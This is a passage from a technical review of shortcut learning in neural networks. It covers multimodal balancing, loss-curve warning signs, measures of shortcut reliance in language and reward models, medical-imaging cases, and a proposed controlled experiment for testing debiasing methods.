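|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.3% | 90.1% | 79.8% |
| Random balancing | 74.1% | 91.4% | 79.9% |
| Balancing guided by speed | 91.0% | 91.4% | 80.2% |
| Best network with one input | 99.1% | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Random balancing achieved 63% of the improvement on digits without measuring speed. The further 17 points are good evidence that speed is a useful guide when one input contains a strong shortcut, but they don't isolate speed as the cause, since a balancing step also changes the information available to a branch.

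The speed in these experiments is also relative, since it compares parts of a single model. Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change the measure, so it avoids the problem of smaller steps, but it doesn't measure how fast the total loss falls. It covers training up to the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, not just the beginning. It also requires separate branches for the two inputs, whereas in BERT a negation word and the rest of the sentence pass through the same weights.

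Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout (2025), in *MILES*, built on this work with a method that slows down only the dominant input. After each epoch, they measure how much each input adds to the network's accuracy. If the difference exceeds a threshold, they multiply the learning rate of the dominant input's part by a fixed factor for the next epoch. Accuracy at recognising emotions from sound and video rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and three other tasks showed smaller gains. On a dataset that pairs photographs with recordings of the class names, they varied the factor:

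| Learning-rate factor | Both inputs | Sound alone | Image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.5% | 57.7% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 95.1% | 75.1% |
| 0.1 | 94.7% | 92.2% | 76.8% |
| 0.01 | 86.7% | 84.4% | 79.0% |

Halving the learning rate for sound helped the network learn from the images. Slowing it further helped image learning only a little more and lowered the whole network's score by up to 13 points. The spoken name correctly identifies the class, so learning it badly had no benefit. A model that learns more slowly and uses its inputs more evenly can therefore perform worse overall.

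The gains from balancing may not carry over to other tasks. Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026), in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, tested six balancing methods on judging sentiment from clips of people speaking. With text and video as inputs, the methods changed accuracy by −0.9 to +1.2 points. With sound and video on the smaller of two datasets, all six did worse than ordinary training. Kaffeza and colleagues argue that such methods mistakenly treat how quickly an input fits the training data as a measure of how much it contributes to correct predictions.

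### Warning signs in ordinary training

*Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) reports a test that is closer to the loss curve. Small networks learned to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and a coloured pixel in the corner of every training image indicated the correct class. In many runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together at first, then a lasting gap opened between them.

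Monin then trained a simple classifier to predict whether a gap of more than 5 points would open within the next 200 steps. It saw nine quantities from the last 100 steps, including the training loss, the size of the gradient and the network's confidence, but never the accuracy without the pixel. Guessing would be right half the time:

| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of training steps | 50% |
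| Current values | 63% |
| Averages over 100 steps | 71% |
| Current values, averages, spreads and slopes | 74% |
| The same, without training loss and accuracy | 71% |

In runs where no gap opened, the classifier raised false alarms at 75–82% of steps when given only current values, but at about 3% when given all four summaries. Recent training history therefore helped predict future shortcut use.

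This supports a weaker claim than the argument requires. The slope of the loss was only one of 36 features, and Monin did not test it alone or report whether a gap tended to follow a fast or a slow fall. On a different network design, accuracy dropped to 58%, although a version that used only confidence and a related measure of uncertainty still reached 65%. Monin also excluded runs in which the gap opened too early to leave enough earlier steps for comparison. In those runs the shortcut came first, which the argument assumes is what normally happens.

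An older experiment shows why training accuracy can't replace such signals. In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) trained some models to separate odd and even digits with a white patch on the even ones, and others without the patch. Both sets of models reached high training accuracy, but their losses on clean test images were very different. The researchers proposed monitoring how much information a model's internal representation keeps about the input. This amount fell sharply once the model had learned to use the patch, but the fall was much weaker when only some of the even digits had one. Their calculation also works only for infinitely wide networks.

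### Measuring reliance

All these comparisons need a measure of reliance. The most common is accuracy on conflicting examples, but that also depends on how well the model has learned the task, so the comparisons also need accuracy on aligned examples. Suppose two models both get 60% of conflicting examples right, but one gets 95% of aligned examples right and the other gets 62%. The first gains 35 points when the shortcut helps and the second gains 2, so the first relies on the shortcut much more. A model that had learned to predict the opposite of what the shortcut suggests would score 100% on conflicting examples, despite relying on the shortcut completely.

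The two groups of examples may also differ in other ways. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites the same pattern that Murali and colleagues found, in which a network detected collapsed lungs better in images with chest drains. If patients with drains have more obvious collapses, that could explain some of the gap.

Changing only the shortcut avoids this problem, because the rest of the example stays the same. *HullProbe* (2026) does this for ship classifiers by recolouring the hull and counting how often a correct prediction changes. Across 35 combinations of planted shortcuts and training methods, this count correlated at −0.97 with accuracy on the worst-scoring group. The two measures therefore agree closely when researchers know the shortcut and can change it without altering anything else.

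Text is harder to edit. *UNMASK* (2026) first looks for existing examples that contain a suspicious cue but don't have the label it suggests. If a model predicts the cue's label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue, the cue is tested again with edited text. The first test takes little work, but only the second keeps the rest of the example the same, and even then an edit can change the right answer.

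Probes are even weaker evidence because they show only what a model represents. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) tried to make them more informative, using two small language models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B. The models learned to classify sentences as positive or negative. In one version of the data, a chosen share of the sentences had a formatting shortcut, with negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, the shortcut was the label "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" before the sentence.

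When the share of capitalization examples rose from 0% to 99%, Llama's accuracy on clean sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, which is no better than guessing. Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. Both models trained on 2,000 examples, only 20 of which were clean at the 99% setting. With 10,000 examples at the same setting, Llama scored 69.6%, so the damage depends on the amount of data as well as the strength of the shortcut. The test sentences had no shortcut, and accuracy might have been lower on sentences where the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer.

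Singh fitted one probe for the sentiment and one for the shortcut. Each probe is a direction in the network's activations, and the measure of entanglement is

entanglement = |cosine of the angle between the two directions|

It is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. For the speaker label, the shortcut probe was almost perfect, but entanglement was low and the harm milder than with capitalization. Singh then added a penalty on entanglement during training. The third shortcut in this table is the overlap of words between premise and hypothesis in MNLI:

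| Shortcut | Llama, standard | Llama, with penalty | Gemma, standard | Gemma, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | 69.6% | 79.6% | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Speaker label | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| Word overlap | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.3% | 91.3% |

The pattern fits the idea that entanglement matters more than whether a probe can find the shortcut. But the four large gains are all exactly 10.0 points, a strange coincidence that is reason to wait for a replication.

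Singh also tried *Just Train Twice*, which gives extra weight to the examples that a first model gets wrong. With the capitalization shortcut, Llama got only 7 of the 10,000 training examples wrong in the first stage, so it got at least 93 of the 100 clean training sentences right. After standard training, it got about 70% of new clean sentences right. The two figures come from different runs, but they suggest that the model had memorized some of the clean examples and that its nearly perfect fit to the training data hid its reliance on the shortcut.

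### Reliance during training

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, measure reliance throughout training and use it to weight the examples. They work with reward models, which score answers and learn from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. The margin is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. For each pair, simple rules produce versions of the preferred answer with plainer formatting or less padding but the same content. The sensitivity of the pair is

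sensitivity = average change in the margin + μ × share of edits that reverse the preference

where μ sets the penalty for a reversal. The pair then gets a weight of 1 minus its sensitivity, but never less than 0.1. If the margin drops from 0.8 to 0.5 after the only edit, the sensitivity is 0.3 and the weight is 0.7.

For a model with 4 billion weights, accuracy on the hard part of a benchmark depended strongly on when they measured sensitivity:

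| Measurement of sensitivity | Accuracy on hard pairs |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 41.3% |
| Once, before training | 38.5% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 40.2% |
| Continually, after the warm-up | 50.0% |

Measuring reliance once did worse than standard training, probably because a model's reliance on a shortcut develops only as it learns. This is a good reason to measure reliance both early and at the end of training. The first two weighted runs also show that down-weighting examples alone doesn't produce the gain.

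Liu and colleagues point out that their edits may remove useful information or leave some of the shortcut in place. They also edit only the preferred answers, and a pair gets a sensitivity of zero if the rules produce no valid edit for it. A low score can therefore mean that the model relies little on the shortcut or that the test could not detect its reliance.

### Training dynamics in medical images

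Hospitals rarely know all the shortcuts in their data, so a warning sign during training would be valuable. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, looked for one in chest X-rays from two makes of scanner. In the training data, 270 of about 43,000 Philips images showed a collapsed lung, but only 36 of about 43,000 from the other make did, so the make of scanner was a useful clue to the diagnosis.

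Researchers applied the method of *Dataset Cartography* to the test images. Three images of collapsed lungs stood out because the network gave their correct label a low average probability during training. They were the only three in the test set from the second scanner. After training on Philips images alone, the network did better on these three, even though none of its training images came from that scanner.

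Three images are very few, but the same separation appeared among the much larger number of images without a collapsed lung. The accuracy scores support the same conclusion. Each score is the share of pairs, one patient with a collapsed lung and one without, in which the network ranks the patient with the collapsed lung higher. The network scored 0.796 on all test images, but only 0.636 on the Philips images and 0.525 on those from the other scanner. Given the group sizes, these scores imply that it ranked the pair correctly at least 95% of the time when only the patient with the collapsed lung had a Philips image. It did much worse when both images came from the same scanner, so it must have relied heavily on the scanner or on something associated with it.

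Sourget and colleagues used training dynamics to help find a likely shortcut, but the pattern became clear only after they sorted the images by scanner.

In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested automatic shortcut detectors, including one based on how losses develop during training. The loss-based detector flagged all three known gender-related shortcuts in photographs of faces but nothing in chest X-rays, where other methods found signs of patients' sex, age and race. Simple probes recovered sex from the X-rays but missed race. Cajas and colleagues caution that a network can encode such an attribute without relying on it. The loss-based detector may therefore have missed a shortcut in the X-rays, or there may have been none.

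### A controlled experiment for a debiasing method

To justify the inference from a slower loss curve, researchers would have to combine a comparable measure of speed with a direct measure of reliance. A planted shortcut is the best place to start, because one can change it without changing the meaning of the text. The artificial code that Utama and colleagues added to MNLI examples would do. The experiment needs five kinds of run:

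1. Standard training on the original data.
2. Training with the debiasing method on the original data.
3. A sham version of the method. It uses the same set of example weights but assigns them at random, or hides the same number of words but chooses them at random. Any penalty stays the same.
4. Standard training with the code randomized, so that it no longer predicts the label.
5. The debiasing method on the randomized data.

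All the runs should use the same optimizer, batch size, number of steps and order of examples. Since a method can change the best learning rate, each kind of run should be tried at several. Five learning rates and five random starting points for each of the five kinds of run would make 125 runs.

At regular intervals, one would pause training, switch off dropout and measure cross-entropy on unmodified examples, without weights or penalties. Aligned and conflicting examples need separate loss curves, for both training and held-out examples. The held-out groups should be large to reduce sampling error. When accuracy is near 50%, its standard error is 1.9 percentage points with 712 examples, the size of the FEVER Symmetric sets, and 0.7 points with 5,000.

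After training, the experimenter changes the code in held-out examples so that it points to a different label, and counts how often the model's prediction changes. Substituting a meaningless code shows how often an edit alone changes the prediction. Accuracy on examples with no code shows how well the model has learned the task.

Comparing runs 1 and 4 would measure how much of the early drop in loss comes from the shortcut, which both Utama and colleagues and Du and colleagues left open. Comparing runs 2 and 3 would show whether the slowdown depends on which words or examples the method targets. But the sham doesn't distinguish a method that correctly targets shortcuts from one that hides the words that matter most for the task, because hiding random words would slow training less than either method.

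The randomized data can separate these two cases. In the two-weight model, a shortcut that is right half the time gives its weight no initial gradient, so only the core weight lowers the loss at first. The table shows how fast the average loss initially falls under three possible effects of a method:

| Effect of the method | Original data | Randomized shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 0.25 |
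| Removes the shortcut | 0.25 (6.8 times slower) | 0.25 (no slower) |
| Makes steps 6.76 times smaller | 0.25 (6.8 times slower) | 0.037 (6.8 times slower) |
| Halves the core input | 1.50 (1.1 times slower) | 0.063 (4 times slower) |

On the randomized data, taking smaller steps still slows training, but a method that only removes the shortcut does not, because there is no usable shortcut left to remove. A method that removes content slows training more than it did on the original data, because the model can no longer use the shortcut to make up for the missing content.

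### What each explanation predicts

The same tests can separate the main explanations for a slow curve. The two loss columns are for held-out examples, and all entries except those for memorization and suppression compare the debiased run with standard training:

| Explanation | Aligned loss | Conflicting loss | Slowdown in the sham run | Slowdown with the shortcut randomized | Final reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
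| Less shortcut use | Falls more slowly | Rises less or falls sooner | Small | Mostly disappears | Lower |
| Smaller steps | Same course, later | Same course, later | About the same | Remains | Same at equal loss |
| Lost content | Falls more slowly | Stays higher | Smaller if the method hides key words | Remains or grows | Same or higher |
| Memorization | Falls | Stays high while the training loss falls | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | High |
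| Shortcut suppresses the core feature | Falls quickly, then levels off | Stays high for a long time | Small | Disappears | High |

No single column is enough to tell the explanations apart. Suppression and less shortcut use both predict that the slowdown disappears once the shortcut is useless, but they predict opposite results for final reliance. Memorization shows up only in the difference between training and held-out examples. Smaller steps are the easiest explanation to test, because a higher learning rate should bring the curves back together, at least early in training. Several explanations can be true at once. For example, reweighting can both reduce shortcut use and shrink the steps, and the difference between the slowdowns on the two datasets would then estimate how much of the slowdown is due to the shortcut.

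If a method passed all these tests, its slower curve would be good evidence of lower shortcut use for that method on that data. To judge the next method by its curve alone, researchers would first need to repeat the experiment with many methods, including ineffective ones, and check across individual models that a larger slowdown goes with lower final reliance on shortcuts. Wu and colleagues had enough networks for such a comparison, but they used relative learning speeds.

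No published study appears to have run these tests together, although separate studies have done most of the parts. Nam and colleagues plotted the losses on shortcut-aligned and shortcut-conflicting examples separately, Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate and measured the effect of shortcuts, and Du and colleagues assigned their shortcut scores at random.
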